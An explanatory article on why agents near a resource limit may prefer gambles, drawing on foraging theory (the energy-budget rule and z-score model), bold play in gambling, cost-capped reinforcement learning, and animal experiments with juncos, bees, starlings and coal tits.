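# When budget-constrained agents turn risk-seeking near their limits

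## What counts as turning risk-seeking near a limit

An agent that is about to run out of something it needs will sometimes prefer a gamble to a steady option that is just as good on average, or even better. Biologists have studied this in hungry animals, economists in people short of money and in failing banks, and computer scientists in software that works under a limit on cost. ("Agent" here means anything that chooses between options.)

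The simplest case comes from research on foraging, and Bateson (2002) sets out the reasoning in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*. A small bird has time for one more meal before a cold night. One patch of ground always yields three seeds, and another yields either none or six, with equal probability. If three seeds are enough to last until morning, the bird is certain to survive on the steady patch and dies half the time if it gambles. If the temperature drops and the bird needs four seeds, it is certain to die on the steady patch and has an even chance of living if it gambles. The better choice switches even though the average yields have not changed. Biologists call this prediction the energy-budget rule.

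"Risk" in this literature means variability of outcome, not danger. The bird that needs four seeds and gambles is choosing the riskier patch in this sense, even though it is less likely to die there.

### Risk attitudes and Jensen's inequality

Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from the mean. The steady patch has a variance of zero. Both outcomes of the gamble lie three seeds from the mean of three, so its variance is nine. When two options have the same mean, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, a risk-averse agent prefers the steadier one, and a risk-seeking agent (biologists often write "risk-prone") prefers the more variable one. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) gives the example of a risk-averse person who would rather have $50 for sure than an even chance of $0 or $100.

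Near a limit, the definition of risk-seeking also has to include taking a gamble with a lower mean than the certain option. For example, a bird that needs four seeds does better with an even chance of none or five than with three for certain, although the gamble averages only two and a half. Taking a gamble with a higher mean does not count as risk-seeking, since a risk-neutral agent would do the same.

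An agent may also accept a gamble for reasons other than its variance. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) discusses an experiment in which dogs and wolves chose between a pellet of dry food and an option that gave either their preferred food or a stone. The wolves chose the second option. The review points out that this does not show whether wolves prefer variable amounts to fixed ones, because the options differed in the kind of reward as well as its variance.

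Why should an agent care about variance at all? Models of foraging from before about 1980 often assumed that it would not, and that an animal simply maximised its expected intake. The answer lies in the difference between an amount and what that amount is worth. Write V(x) for the worth of x seeds to the agent. For an evolutionary biologist V is usually reproductive value (roughly, expected contribution to future generations), and for an economist it is utility. If each extra seed adds less than the one before, V is concave, and Jensen's inequality holds:

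E[V(X)] ≤ V(E[X])

The average worth of a gamble is then at most the worth of its average. If each extra seed adds more than the last, V is convex and the inequality runs the other way. Some small numbers, all for the same two patches:

| Worth of x seeds | Three for certain | Even chance of none or six | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 1.73 | 1.22 | Steady |
| x (straight line) | 3 | 3 | Neither |
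| x² (convex) | 9 | 18 | Gamble |
| 1 if x is at least 3, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Steady |
| 1 if x is at least 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |

The agent with the square-root function values the gamble the same as one and a half seeds for certain, a figure economists call the certainty equivalent. This is half the gamble's mean, so the agent would give up as much as one and a half seeds, on average, to avoid the variance. For the agent with the squared function, the certainty equivalent is about 4.2 seeds, so the steady patch would need to offer a bonus to match the gamble.

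The two bottom rows describe the hungry bird. A function with a step is neither concave nor convex, so Jensen's inequality does not settle the choice over the whole range, but comparing the function with a straight line still works. A line from the worth of zero seeds to the worth of six has a height of 0.5 at three seeds, which is the average worth of the gamble. If the step is at three seeds, the worth of three seeds is above the line and the steady patch is better. Moving the step to four puts the worth of three seeds below the line, so the gamble is better.

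Alaoui and Penta's *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* (2022) develops a general theory of such reversals within ordinary expected-utility theory, the standard account in which an agent weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability. The theory sets a threshold between failure and success. An agent with "failure avoidance", one of the attitudes the paper defines, takes risks when failure is likely and turns cautious once success is likely enough. The bird that needs four seeds follows the same pattern. Suppose it can either gamble, getting six seeds with probability p and otherwise none, or take the gamble's average, 6p seeds, for certain. With the same value function throughout, it should gamble when p is below 2/3, because the certain amount is then less than four seeds, and take the certain amount when p is 2/3 or higher.

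### Budgets, caps, targets and the time left

"Near a limit" can describe several situations, and they do not always come together.

A budget is a stock that choices run down or replenish, such as energy, money, or the text a language model may still produce. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, use about the barest version possible. Each reward, positive or negative, changes the budget by its own amount, and an agent whose budget reaches zero must stop and earns nothing more. The limit is the point of exhaustion. (Because the budget cannot go below zero, the agent also escapes any loss larger than what it holds, which is limited liability.)

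A cap on cost works differently. Engineers use such caps in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward while limiting some measure of harm. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines simulated navigation tasks in which the cost counts safety violations and is capped at 25 over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Because costs are never negative, the program cannot win back permitted cost it has used. Crossing the cap need not end the episode. The cap also usually applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode can go far past 25 without breaking the rule.

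A limit can also be a target the agent has not yet reached, like the bird's four seeds. The shortfall is the gap between what the agent can expect to obtain by safe means and what it needs, which is one seed in this case. Having a shortfall is different from having a low budget. A bird with one seed's worth of reserves that needs four by nightfall has no shortfall, since the steady patch brings it to exactly four. But a bird with twenty seeds' worth that needs twenty-five is two short even after feeding at the steady patch, and only the gamble can save it. Houston and Rosenström criticize some writers for missing that low reserves do not by themselves make risk-seeking the best policy.

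An agent may also have more than one target. In an example from the same review, one amount of food lets an animal survive the night and a larger amount lets it reproduce as well. If the animal's average intake lies between the two, its best option can be a moderately variable one that sometimes reaches the higher amount and never drops below the lower.

The horizon is the number of decisions, or the time, left before outcomes count. A bird that needs five more seeds by dusk, and gets three from each visit to a steady patch, will fall two short if it has one choice left but has no shortfall if it has two. At dusk, energy below the survival threshold has no value, but earlier in the day it has some, because the bird may still make up the difference. Houston and Rosenström show that the value function is then a smooth S-shaped curve, which becomes a step only as time runs out. Saying that an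 agent is close to its limit therefore means little without saying how long it has left.

### Three different claims

When someone reports that an agent "turns risk-seeking" as its budget shrinks, they could be claiming any of three things.

Turning risk-seeking near a limit could mean that the agent's taste for risk changes. A person who is nearly out of money might come to like long odds, or stop minding them. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) presents a model of roughly this kind, in which attention shifts between a survival point and an aspiration level. Risk-taking depends on the decision-maker's resources and on which of the two points they are attending to.

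Or they could mean that the taste is constant and the payoffs near the limit reward variance. The bird is the plain example, since it wants to live at every temperature and to the same degree. Jarne Ornia and colleagues make the same kind of claim about artificial agents. They give the agent the risk-neutral objective of maximising its total reward, and derive every departure from the highest-average action from the rule that play stops at zero. (They use "risk-seeking" in a sense of their own, for picking the action with the most to gain from good outcomes while ignoring how bad the bad ones are. They say themselves that this does not match the usual definition.)

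Stefánsson and Bradley think a changed taste for risk differs from a changed payoff, and they illustrate this with a story from the philosopher Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and he turns down an even chance of having no copies or three. A decision analyst concludes that he must be risk-averse. The gambler disagrees, because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, so he would risk a real loss for almost no gain. Somebody else might refuse the same bet because they dislike gambling. The reason for refusing seems to matter to anyone who wants to predict what happens when circumstances change, though some decision theorists consider it irrelevant because they think a utility function merely summarises choices. If the gambler could sell spare copies for what the first is worth to him, he should take the bet, while the person who dislikes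 gambling might still refuse.

The remaining claim is different because it concerns only the agent's outcomes. These may have a heavy tail, meaning here that a small share of episodes turn out very costly, even if the agent's behaviour never responds to the remaining budget. Tetteh and Fleming give an example with 100 episodes, of which 90 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each. The average cost is 10, below the cap of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes average four times the cap. These figures don't imply that the program took more risks as its costs mounted.

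An agent may fail to change its behavior near a limit because it can't tell how much of its budget it has used. In the standard setup, a policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) takes in the current state of the environment, which need not include the cost so far. *SCPO* (2023) gives a small example with ten-step episodes and a cost cap of five. After five costly steps the agent should switch to the costless action, but without a running total it can only guess when to do so. *Sauté RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can learn to "tread carefully" at some budget levels. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also includes the remaining budget in the state. An agent can become more or less careful near the limit only if it has this information or observes something else that tracks the cost.

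### What would tell them apart

An agent that does not respond to its budget is the easiest to identify. The test is to vary only the remaining budget, keeping the situation and options the same, and count how often the agent makes each choice. If the proportions stay the same, the agent is not responding to its budget, even if its worst results are very bad. The distribution of final costs is not enough to show this, because an agent that grows reckless after early losses could produce the same distribution as one that runs the same small chance of disaster every time.

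Separating taste from payoffs is harder, and a theorem explains why. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies an agent with a fallback that it can take after seeing how a gamble turned out. Suppose an agent with the square-root function from the table is guaranteed two seeds. The steady patch still gives three. The gamble now gives two or six, and its average worth rises from 1.22 to 1.93, above the steady patch's 1.73. The agent used to refuse the gamble and now takes it, so an observer who did not know about the guarantee would conclude that its taste had changed.

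Curello and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Gaining a fallback always makes choices less risk-averse, and under mild conditions, any observed fall in risk aversion could have come from some fallback. In their simplest case, observed risk aversion equals true risk aversion minus the strength of the fallback. Observed risk aversion of zero could come from a true value of zero with no fallback, or from a true value of two with a fallback of strength two. We can therefore infer from choices only that an agent's true risk aversion is at least as high as its observed risk aversion. But if an agent becomes more cautious near its limit, gaining a fallback cannot be the explanation.

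So an experimenter has to change the situation itself, in the bird's case by keeping its reserves low and varying the requirement. If payoffs drive the choice, the bird's preference should switch as the requirement passes three seeds, a point that can be calculated in advance. If low reserves have changed its taste for risk, it should keep gambling even when three seeds are more than enough. Removing a fallback or lengthening the horizon gives a similar test. None of these tests is conclusive, since an agent may face a threshold or safety net that the experimenter has not noticed, but a switch at the predicted point is hard to explain as a general change in taste for risk.

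For birds, banks and software, being close to a limit can make either the more variable option or the steadier one the better choice. The questions are when it favours each, and whether the agents researchers have observed were responding to the limit at all.

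## When a gamble raises the chance of meeting a requirement

A choice between three seeds for certain and an even chance of six is simpler than the choices a real bird faces. A real bird makes many small finds in a day, and its total varies wherever it feeds. The biologist David Stephens published a model of this case in 1981, and *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) treats it as the standard example of the theory. As before, the bird survives the night only if its energy reserves at dusk exceed a requirement, R.

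### The z-score model

Stephens assumed that the bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean, m, is what the bird can expect to have by then, and the standard deviation, s, is the square root of the variance. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation, which begins by measuring how far the requirement lies above the mean in standard deviations:

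z = (R − m) / s

The chance of failure is Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is one half and Φ rises with z, so the bird does best with the lowest z it can get. Suppose it cannot change its mean but can choose a steadier or a more variable way of feeding. The effect of extra spread on z is

∂z/∂s = (m − R) / s²

and its sign depends only on whether m is above or below R. A bird that expects more than it needs makes failure likelier by adding spread, and a bird that expects less than it needs makes failure less likely. That is the energy-budget rule. (Biologists say that these birds are on "positive" and "negative" energy budgets, where "budget" means an expected balance and not a stock.)

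With a requirement of 100, the chances of failure are:

| Mean reserves at dusk | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 84% | 60% |
| 105 | 16% | 40% |

Extra spread moves z toward zero from either side, which moves the chance of failure toward 50%. That helps the bird with a mean of 95, but as long as its reserves follow a bell curve around 95, no amount of variance will give it better than an even chance of meeting the requirement. If it has several options with that mean, it should take the most variable one, while the bird with a mean of 105 should take the steadiest.

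Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, graphs the same result, holding the mean fixed and varying the requirement. The curves for the steady and variable options cross where the requirement equals the mean.

### Paying for variance with a lower average

More variable options often have worse averages too. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, give the general condition: the best option is the one with the largest value of (m − R)/s, which is the same as the lowest z. Two options are equally good when their z-scores match. If the steadier option has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the more variable one has standard deviation s₂, the break-even mean for the variable option is

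m₂ = R − (s₂/s₁)(R − m₁)

For the bird with a steady option of 95 ± 5, an option with a standard deviation of 20 breaks even at a mean of 80, which is 15 units below the steady option's mean. At a mean of 90, the variable option fails 69% of the time, well below the steady option's 84%. For the bird with a steady option of 105 ± 5, the same formula gives a break-even mean of 120, so the variable option would have to yield 15 units more on average than the steady one.

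McNamara and Houston also describe a model in which a bird can either eat only the more profitable of two kinds of prey or eat both kinds. Eating both can lower its average intake but makes that intake steadier. When reserves are high and dusk is near, the bird should eat both, accepting a lower average for safety. When reserves are lower, it should hold out for the better prey. Holding out raises both the mean and the variance of its intake, so it would not count as risk-seeking in the sense used here.

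### Bold and timid play

Gamblers can face a similar problem spread over many bets. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed it in a 1965 book. Shepp (2009) illustrates it with a gambler whom the mafia will kill unless she repays her debt in full. She has less than she owes and can get more only by playing casino games with the odds against her.

Take American roulette, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38 and pays an amount equal to the stake. The gambler has 10 units and needs 20. If she stakes all 10 at once, she succeeds 47.4% of the time. If she bets one unit at a time until she has 20 or nothing, the chance comes from a formula that Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives for a starting fortune x, a target a, a probability p of winning each bet and a probability q of losing it:

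((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

With these numbers it is about 26%. Larger fixed stakes fall in between, and if the odds were the other way round, with 20 wins in 38, the order would reverse:

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 20 at roulette | Chance with the odds reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 74.1% |

The size of the stake matters even though every bet has the same odds, because it changes how much the gambler stakes in total. Play always ends at either 0 or 20, so her chance of success is her average final fortune divided by 20. At roulette she loses an average of about 0.05 units for each unit she stakes. One bet of 10 therefore loses about half a unit on average, which leaves an average of 9.5 and a success rate of 47.4%. If she bets one unit at a time, she makes about 92 bets and loses 4.8 units on average.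 When the odds are in her favour, each unit staked adds to her average final fortune, so she should bet small to stake as much in total as she can before play ends. Siegrist shows that if the house then sets no minimum stake, she can get as close to certain success as she likes.

Dubins and Savage proved that in an unfavourable game of this kind no strategy beats what they called bold play, which is to stake everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. A gambler with 15 units who needs 20 therefore stakes 5, and if she loses she stakes her remaining 10. She succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 53% for one-unit bets. Bold play is risk-seeking compared with keeping her 15 units, because she accepts a lower average for a chance at the target, but not compared with one-unit bets, which leave her with even less on average.

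A gambler who makes a small stake isn't necessarily playing timidly, either. Suppose she has 3 units and needs 8. Bold play stakes all 3. She could instead stake 1, aiming to reach 4 first and then double it. Both plans succeed with probability p² + p²q, and Siegrist shows that infinitely many strategies are equally good.

When stakes are capped, the boldest bet can be a mistake. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why, following an argument by Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth. For example, a gambler has 49 units, needs 100, and may stake at most 30. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19, and three wins in a row take her only to 98. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to exactly 100. The smaller stake is better when the chance of winning each bet is low enough. Schweinsberg proves that if the cap is an irrational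 fraction of the target, bold play is never the best strategy, however small the house's advantage. A gambler in an unfavourable game should still limit how much she stakes in total, but betting the maximum is only sometimes the way to do that.

### What a deadline adds

A deadline changes little at roulette, since bold play is already quick. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* (1989) proves that bold play remains optimal in continuous-time versions of unfavourable games when playing time is limited. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves the same for separate bets that win no more than half the time and pay no more than the stake.

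In a favourable game, a deadline alone can make a gambler bet big, because timid play needs time. Suppose she has 10 units, needs 20, wins 20 games in 38, and can play only three more. Her best plan is to stake 5 and then play boldly. She reaches 20 if she wins any two of the three games, which happens 53.9% of the time. With only one game left, she has to stake everything to reach 20, and she succeeds 52.6% of the time. With unlimited time and tiny stakes, she would be almost certain to succeed.

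A bird can usually switch options before its deadline at dusk, but McNamara and Houston point out that the z-score model assumes a single irrevocable choice at the start of the day. If the bird can switch freely, its best rule is to add its current reserves to the average intake it can expect before dusk, then take the steadier option if the total is above R and the more variable one if it is below. When the options have equal means, this looks just like the energy-budget rule, applied again at every moment.

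Being able to switch greatly improves the bird's chance of survival, though. A bird that expects to reach exactly R has a 50% chance if it must choose once. If it can switch, McNamara and Houston give its chance as s₂/(s₁ + s₂), which is 80% with standard deviations of s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 20. The bird takes the riskier option while it is behind and changes to the safer one as soon as it is ahead, so it can protect a lead gained by luck. When the means differ, the switching point is the break-even point for a single choice over the remaining time.

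Variable waiting times can have the same effect as variable amounts. Suppose a bird needs ten items in the next 95 minutes to survive. If it uses a source that supplies one item exactly every ten minutes, it will get only nine and die. If it uses a source that takes either five or fifteen minutes per item, with equal probability, it may get ten in time. McNamara and Houston derive this version of the rule from a model by Zabludoff and colleagues, and their own calculations suggest that it remains a good approximation when the bird can switch between sources.

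### How far the premises carry the result

The most important premise is that the payoff is all-or-nothing. Suppose instead that a shortfall of ten units is ten times as bad as a shortfall of one. The bird with a mean of 95 then has an average shortfall of about 5.4 units on the steady option (counting days without one as zero) and 10.7 on the variable option. The variable option still fails less often, but its larger shortfalls outweigh that advantage, so the bird should choose the steady one. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) builds this distinction between the frequency and size of failures into a theory of investing for a fixed goal by a fixed date. It scores an investor's failures with lower partial moments, which average the shortfall after raising it to a chosen power. A power of zero counts only how often the investor misses the goal, and higher powers put increasing weight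 on large misses.

The payoff need not be a perfect step. McNamara and Houston found that the bird's switching line keeps the same slope when they round off the step's corners. The rule does require a point below which further losses stop mattering much. Death from starvation and losing a match both fit that description. *Thresholded Rewards* studies timed games in which the score difference counts only as a win, a loss or a tie when time runs out, so the strategy most likely to win need not have the best average score. Chance constraints are similar because they limit how often a system may exceed a cost, but not by how much.

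The model also assumes that the requirement is known, but a bird feeding in the afternoon does not know how cold the night will be. If R itself follows a bell curve, independent of the bird's luck in feeding, s in the formula becomes √(s² + u²), where u is the standard deviation of the requirement. The rule still favors the same option, since the sign still depends on which mean is larger, but the advantage may shrink. With an average requirement of 100 and u = 20, the bird with a mean of 95 fails 60% of the time on the steady option and 57% on the variable one. The gamble lowered the chance of failure by 24 percentage points when the requirement was certain, and now lowers it by fewer than three.

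Assuming normally distributed outcomes is reasonable for a day of many small finds, but not for a single choice between simple gambles. Kacelnik and Bateson describe an experiment that offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, either four seeds or an even chance of one or seven. If a junco had one such choice left and needed six seeds, it should gamble. If it needed eight, neither option would provide enough, and the rule would not favor either. A normal distribution cannot represent this case because it always gives some chance of meeting the requirement.

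The shape of a gamble can also matter more than its variance. Suppose an option pays 100 units 95% of the time and nothing otherwise, so its mean is 95 and its standard deviation is about 22. If the requirement is 100 and exactly 100 is enough, this option fails only 5% of the time, whereas one whose payoffs follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation fails 59% of the time. No option that averages 95 and cannot go below zero can do better, because a higher chance of reaching 100 would push the average above 95. Siegrist's formulas also show that in a fair game, one that favours neither side, a gambler with 95 units who needs 100 succeeds 95% of the time, whether she plays boldly or timidly. For an agent just short of a requirement, the best gamble may be one that usually pays slightly more than the safe option and very occasionally loses everything.

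### The gradual budget rule

Lim and colleagues keep the z-score model but object to how biologists have used it. Biologists usually treat the result as all-or-nothing, so an animal either prefers the option the rule predicts or counts as evidence against the rule. Lim and colleagues propose measuring how much the choice matters by subtracting the chance of survival on the steady option from the chance on the variable one. A positive difference favours the gamble, and its size indicates how strongly natural selection should favour animals that take it.

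The table gives this difference for a variable option with a standard deviation of 20 and a requirement of 100. The middle column compares that option with a perfectly steady one, as Lim and colleagues do in their main analysis. In the last column, the steadier option also varies a little, which their more general measure allows.

| Mean of both options | Against no spread | Against a standard deviation of 5 |
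|---|---|---|
| 60 | +2 points | +2 points |
| 80 | +16 | +16 |
| 95 | +40 | +24 |
| 105 | −40 | −24 |
| 120 | −16 | −16 |
| 140 | −2 | −2 |

The choice hardly matters when a bird's mean is far from the requirement. A bird with a mean of 140 will almost certainly live whatever it does, and one with a mean of 60 will almost certainly die. The z-score can change a lot in these cases even though the chance of failure changes little. At a mean of 140, cutting the standard deviation from 20 to 5 moves z from −2 to −8, but the chance of failure falls only from about 2% to practically zero. Lim and colleagues conclude that indifference in such an animal is not evidence against the energy-budget rule, and that even a preference opposite to the rule's prediction reduces survival too little for selection to remove it.

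The switch is gradual only when the steadier option also has some spread or the requirement is uncertain. Against a perfectly steady option, the preference fades as the bird moves away from the requirement, but at the requirement it flips from nearly +50 points to nearly −50. In the last column, the difference passes through zero at a mean of 100 and peaks at about 29 points when the mean is roughly 9 units short, so an experimenter looking for risk-seeking in that situation should not put the animals right at the threshold.

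An obvious objection to the gradual rule is that it fits almost any behaviour. Far from the requirement, it allows risk-seeking, risk aversion and indifference, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that other needs determine the choice where survival doesn't. One such need is breeding, the second target in Houston and Rosenström's example. Suppose an animal needs 100 units to survive and 300 to breed, gives the two equal weight, and expects 290. Compared with a steady option, one with a standard deviation of 100 lowers its chance of survival by about 3 percentage points but raises its chance of breeding from zero to 46%, so the animal should gamble. Similarly, the danger of starving during the day can explain caution in an animal that expects to fall short. These explanations are plausible, but each adds a threshold that researchers must measure independently before they can test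 the explanation.

McNamara and Houston earlier suggested a stricter kind of gradual rule, in which animals misjudge the value of their options and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rule predicts that animals will choose each of two almost equally good options about half the time. Lim and colleagues reject that prediction because weak selection should permit a preference for either option. They may be right about selection, but the stricter rule is easier to refute, since a steady preference far from any threshold would count against it.

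The strength of selection depends on how often animals are in each position, as well as on the difference in survival. McNamara and Houston therefore multiply the loss in survival from a wrong choice by the probability of facing that choice. Playing safe when a gamble is needed can lower a bird's chance of survival about as much as gambling when it should play safe. But few living birds are ever in a position where they need to gamble, because birds in that position tend to die overnight. In their model, a bird that always takes the steadier option dies only slightly more often than one that follows the best policy, while a bird that always takes the more variable option dies much more often.

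## Does the energy-budget rule hold in animals?

The first direct test of the energy-budget rule appeared in 1980, a year before Stephens published his model of it. Caraco, Martindale and Whittam let yellow-eyed juncos choose between a feeding station with a constant number of millet seeds and one with a variable number. They set each bird's expected intake by depriving it of food beforehand and controlling the wait between servings. The same birds preferred the constant station when they could expect to meet the day's needs and the variable one when they could not.

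Researchers have since run similar tests on bees, fish, shrews, rats and even pea plants. Some found the same switch, but most did not.

### The junco experiments

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, followed up the first test by testing four birds of a related species. At 10°C and with ten hours of light, a 19-gram junco needed about 765 seeds a day to hold its weight. It ate about 163 in the first hour and a half, which left 602. After that, Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours, then fed the bird at a rate that would give it well over, close to or well under 602 seeds by the end of the day.

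In each test, one station gave a constant amount of food and the other gave one of two equally likely amounts with the same mean. The test began with 24 trials in which only one station had food, so that the bird could learn what each one offered. The bird then made 25 free choices, and Caraco counted 18 or more visits to one station as a preference.

| Budget | Food withheld | Seeds per hour afterwards | Total by end of day (602 needed) | Tests favouring constant | No preference | Tests favouring variable |
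|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 hour | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 hours | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 hours | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The effect was large. On the positive budget, one bird chose four seeds over an even chance of one or seven in 22 of 25 choices. On the negative budget, it never chose the four seeds. But the 84 tests came from very few animals. Only two of the four birds went through both of these budgets, and both had the positive one first.

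The birds in the early junco experiments also couldn't raise their daily intake by gambling. As Kacelnik and Bateson point out, the experimenters kept each bird on its intended budget by making the wait after each serving proportional to the serving's size. The variable station therefore varied in delay as well as in amount.

The birds on the negative budget could not have reached their requirement by luck, even if the waits had been fixed. They could expect 270 seeds, and no variable option gave more than twice its mean, so a bird that won every gamble would have ended the day with at most 540. A junco can presumably survive a night on less than it needs to hold its weight, but the experiment did not measure how much less. The juncos may have been following a tendency that helps in the wild, but their choices don't show that they were responding to their actual chances of reaching the requirement.

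Temperature is a cleaner way to change the energy budget, because cold raises the amount of energy a bird needs without changing the food. In 1990 Caraco and five colleagues tested yellow-eyed juncos at 1°C, where the average serving was too small to maintain their weight, and at 19°C, where it was enough. Kacelnik and Bateson give the options as four seeds or an even chance of one or seven, while Bateson gives them as three seeds or an even chance of none or six. The birds chose the station with the variable reward 60% of the time at 1°C and 37% of the time at 19°C.

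The junco experiment comes close to separating a change in payoffs from a change in taste, because the experimenters varied the birds' energy requirement and kept the food options the same. But with only two temperatures, it can't show whether the birds' preference switched at the point where the requirement exceeded their average intake. The result would look the same if cold made juncos like variable food more for some other reason.

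Kacelnik and Bateson also doubt that the birds knew what they were choosing between. Each day began with 16 trials in which the birds had no choice, half of them at the variable station, and many birds behaved much the same on all three days of the test. These birds had apparently settled on a preference after about eight visits to the variable station. Estimating a 50% chance to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 96 visits. The birds' limited experience is a fair reason to doubt how well they could optimise, but it doesn't explain the result, since they had equally little experience at both temperatures.

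### Bees, fish, shrews and peas

A worker bumblebee gathers food for its colony, so the relevant reserve is the colony's store. Kacelnik and Bateson summarise two experiments that manipulated this store. In 1990 Cartar and Dill added sugar solution to colonies' stores or removed it, and let the workers feed from artificial flowers. The bees avoided flowers with variable rewards when the store was full, but either preferred them or had no preference when it was depleted.

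Cartar ran a similar test in 1991 with two wild plants, seablush and dwarf huckleberry, which differ in how variable their rewards are. This time the bees had no preference when the store was full and preferred the more variable plant when it was depleted. In both experiments, the bees' preferences shifted in the predicted direction but did not fully reverse. In 1994, Banschbach and Waddington found no preference in honeybees, whether the researchers added honeycombs to the colony or removed them.

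In nectar experiments, two kinds of flower with the same average volume may not give bees the same average rate of intake, because bees spend longer on fuller flowers, but not in proportion to the extra nectar. Kacelnik and Bateson suspect that some apparent responses to variance in bees are really responses to this difference in intake rate. That could explain a fixed preference, but less easily one that changes with how much food the colony has stored.

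Several other small animals switched from avoiding variable food to seeking it. Bitterlings and sticklebacks, both small fish, switched after a longer time without eating, and common shrews switched when the experimenters lengthened the wait between servings.

The energy-budget rule has also been tested in pea plants. In 2016 Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a variable supply. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average supply was poor, and more in the constant pot when it was rich. The researchers argued that this followed from the energy-budget rule, because a plant's fitness rises along an S-shaped curve as nutrients increase.

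Houston and Rosenström accept that the peas responded to variability but reject the link to the rule. The rule assumes that only the total gained by the end of the day matters. For a growing plant the order matters too, because a plant that has rich soil first and poor soil later will have a different body from one that has poor soil first.

The result may not require a response to risk. Suppose each root's growth depends only on the nutrients around it and follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is convex where nutrients are scarce and concave where they are plentiful, so Jensen's inequality is enough to produce the pattern.

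### Starlings and coal tits

The clearest failure of the energy-budget rule comes from starlings. Abreu and Kacelnik (1999), in *Energy budgets and risk-sensitive foraging in starlings*, gave them a choice between a certain five units of food and a gamble that also averaged five, giving two units with probability 2/3 and eleven with probability 1/3. On the positive budget, the birds could eat as much in a day as they would with unlimited food. On the negative budget, the experimenters rationed them so that they lost weight steadily, though never below 80% of their normal weight. The starlings preferred the certain five units on both budgets.

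Another experiment on starlings found the opposite of the effect the rule predicts. Bateson let the birds choose among three options, which gave a constant, a moderately variable or a highly variable number of pellets. The colder the aviary, the more strongly they preferred the constant option to the moderately variable one.

Bateson suggests that the animals may have had separate thresholds for surviving and breeding. Cold raises both, so a moderately variable option that is safe in warm conditions risks starvation in the cold. When Hurly and Oseen offered wild rufous hummingbirds three kinds of flower, the birds preferred the moderately variable one, which also fits two thresholds better than one. But they preferred the constant flower when offered only two kinds. No model that gives each option a fixed value can explain that reversal.

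Results in coal tits were mixed. These birds weigh about 9 grams and can starve within hours, so they should be good candidates for the rule. Bautista, Martin and colleagues (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Coal Tits*, kept four of them at 24°C and at 14°C for 15 days each, with two starting warm and two cold. The amount of food was always the same, and only the delay varied. At one feeder, the delay was 3 or 30 seconds, with equal probability. At the other, it was constant within each round of trials. A computer lengthened this constant delay when the bird preferred that feeder and shortened it when the bird preferred the variable one, and the delay settled where the bird valued the two feeders equally.

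A bird that is indifferent to variance should settle at the average delay, 16.5 seconds. In the cold, the birds settled at 8.5 seconds on average, so they would give up a much shorter average wait for a chance of food in three seconds. In the warm, one bird settled at 29 seconds, which is risk-averse, while the other three still settled below 16.5. All four birds preferred variable delays less strongly in the warm than in the cold, but the change in energy budget reversed the preference in only one.

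The statistics in this experiment look stronger than they are. Bautista and colleagues tested each bird on its last 50 rounds, but those rounds are not independent observations because each delay was the previous one plus or minus a small step. The safest evidence is that all four birds moved in the direction the rule predicts, which would happen one time in sixteen if each bird's direction were random.

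The gamble also could hardly have affected the birds' survival. Judging by the amounts they ate, the birds took about 60 rewards in a nine-hour day. Choosing the variable feeder every time would typically change the day's total wait by less than two minutes, less than the usual gap between two rewards.

### What the reviews counted

Kacelnik and Bateson tabulated 59 studies on 28 species. Experimenters manipulated the animals' budgets in 24 of the studies, of which 18 varied the amount of food, five varied the delay, and one varied both.

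Fourteen experiments with variable amounts found at least some shift toward risk-seeking on lower budgets, and eight of these found a complete switch from significant risk aversion to significant risk-seeking. Caraco and colleagues ran four of the eight. No experiment with variable delays produced a convincing shift. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true number of failures was higher, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish.

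In experiments that did not manipulate energy budgets, most animals avoided variable amounts of food, some were indifferent, and a few preferred them. Almost all preferred variable delays before getting food.

Hunger did not explain the exceptions well. Experimenters usually keep pigeons at about 80% of their normal weight, so the birds' energy budgets should be similar across laboratories. Yet in experiments with variable amounts, pigeons were risk-averse in two, indifferent in three, and risk-seeking in three.

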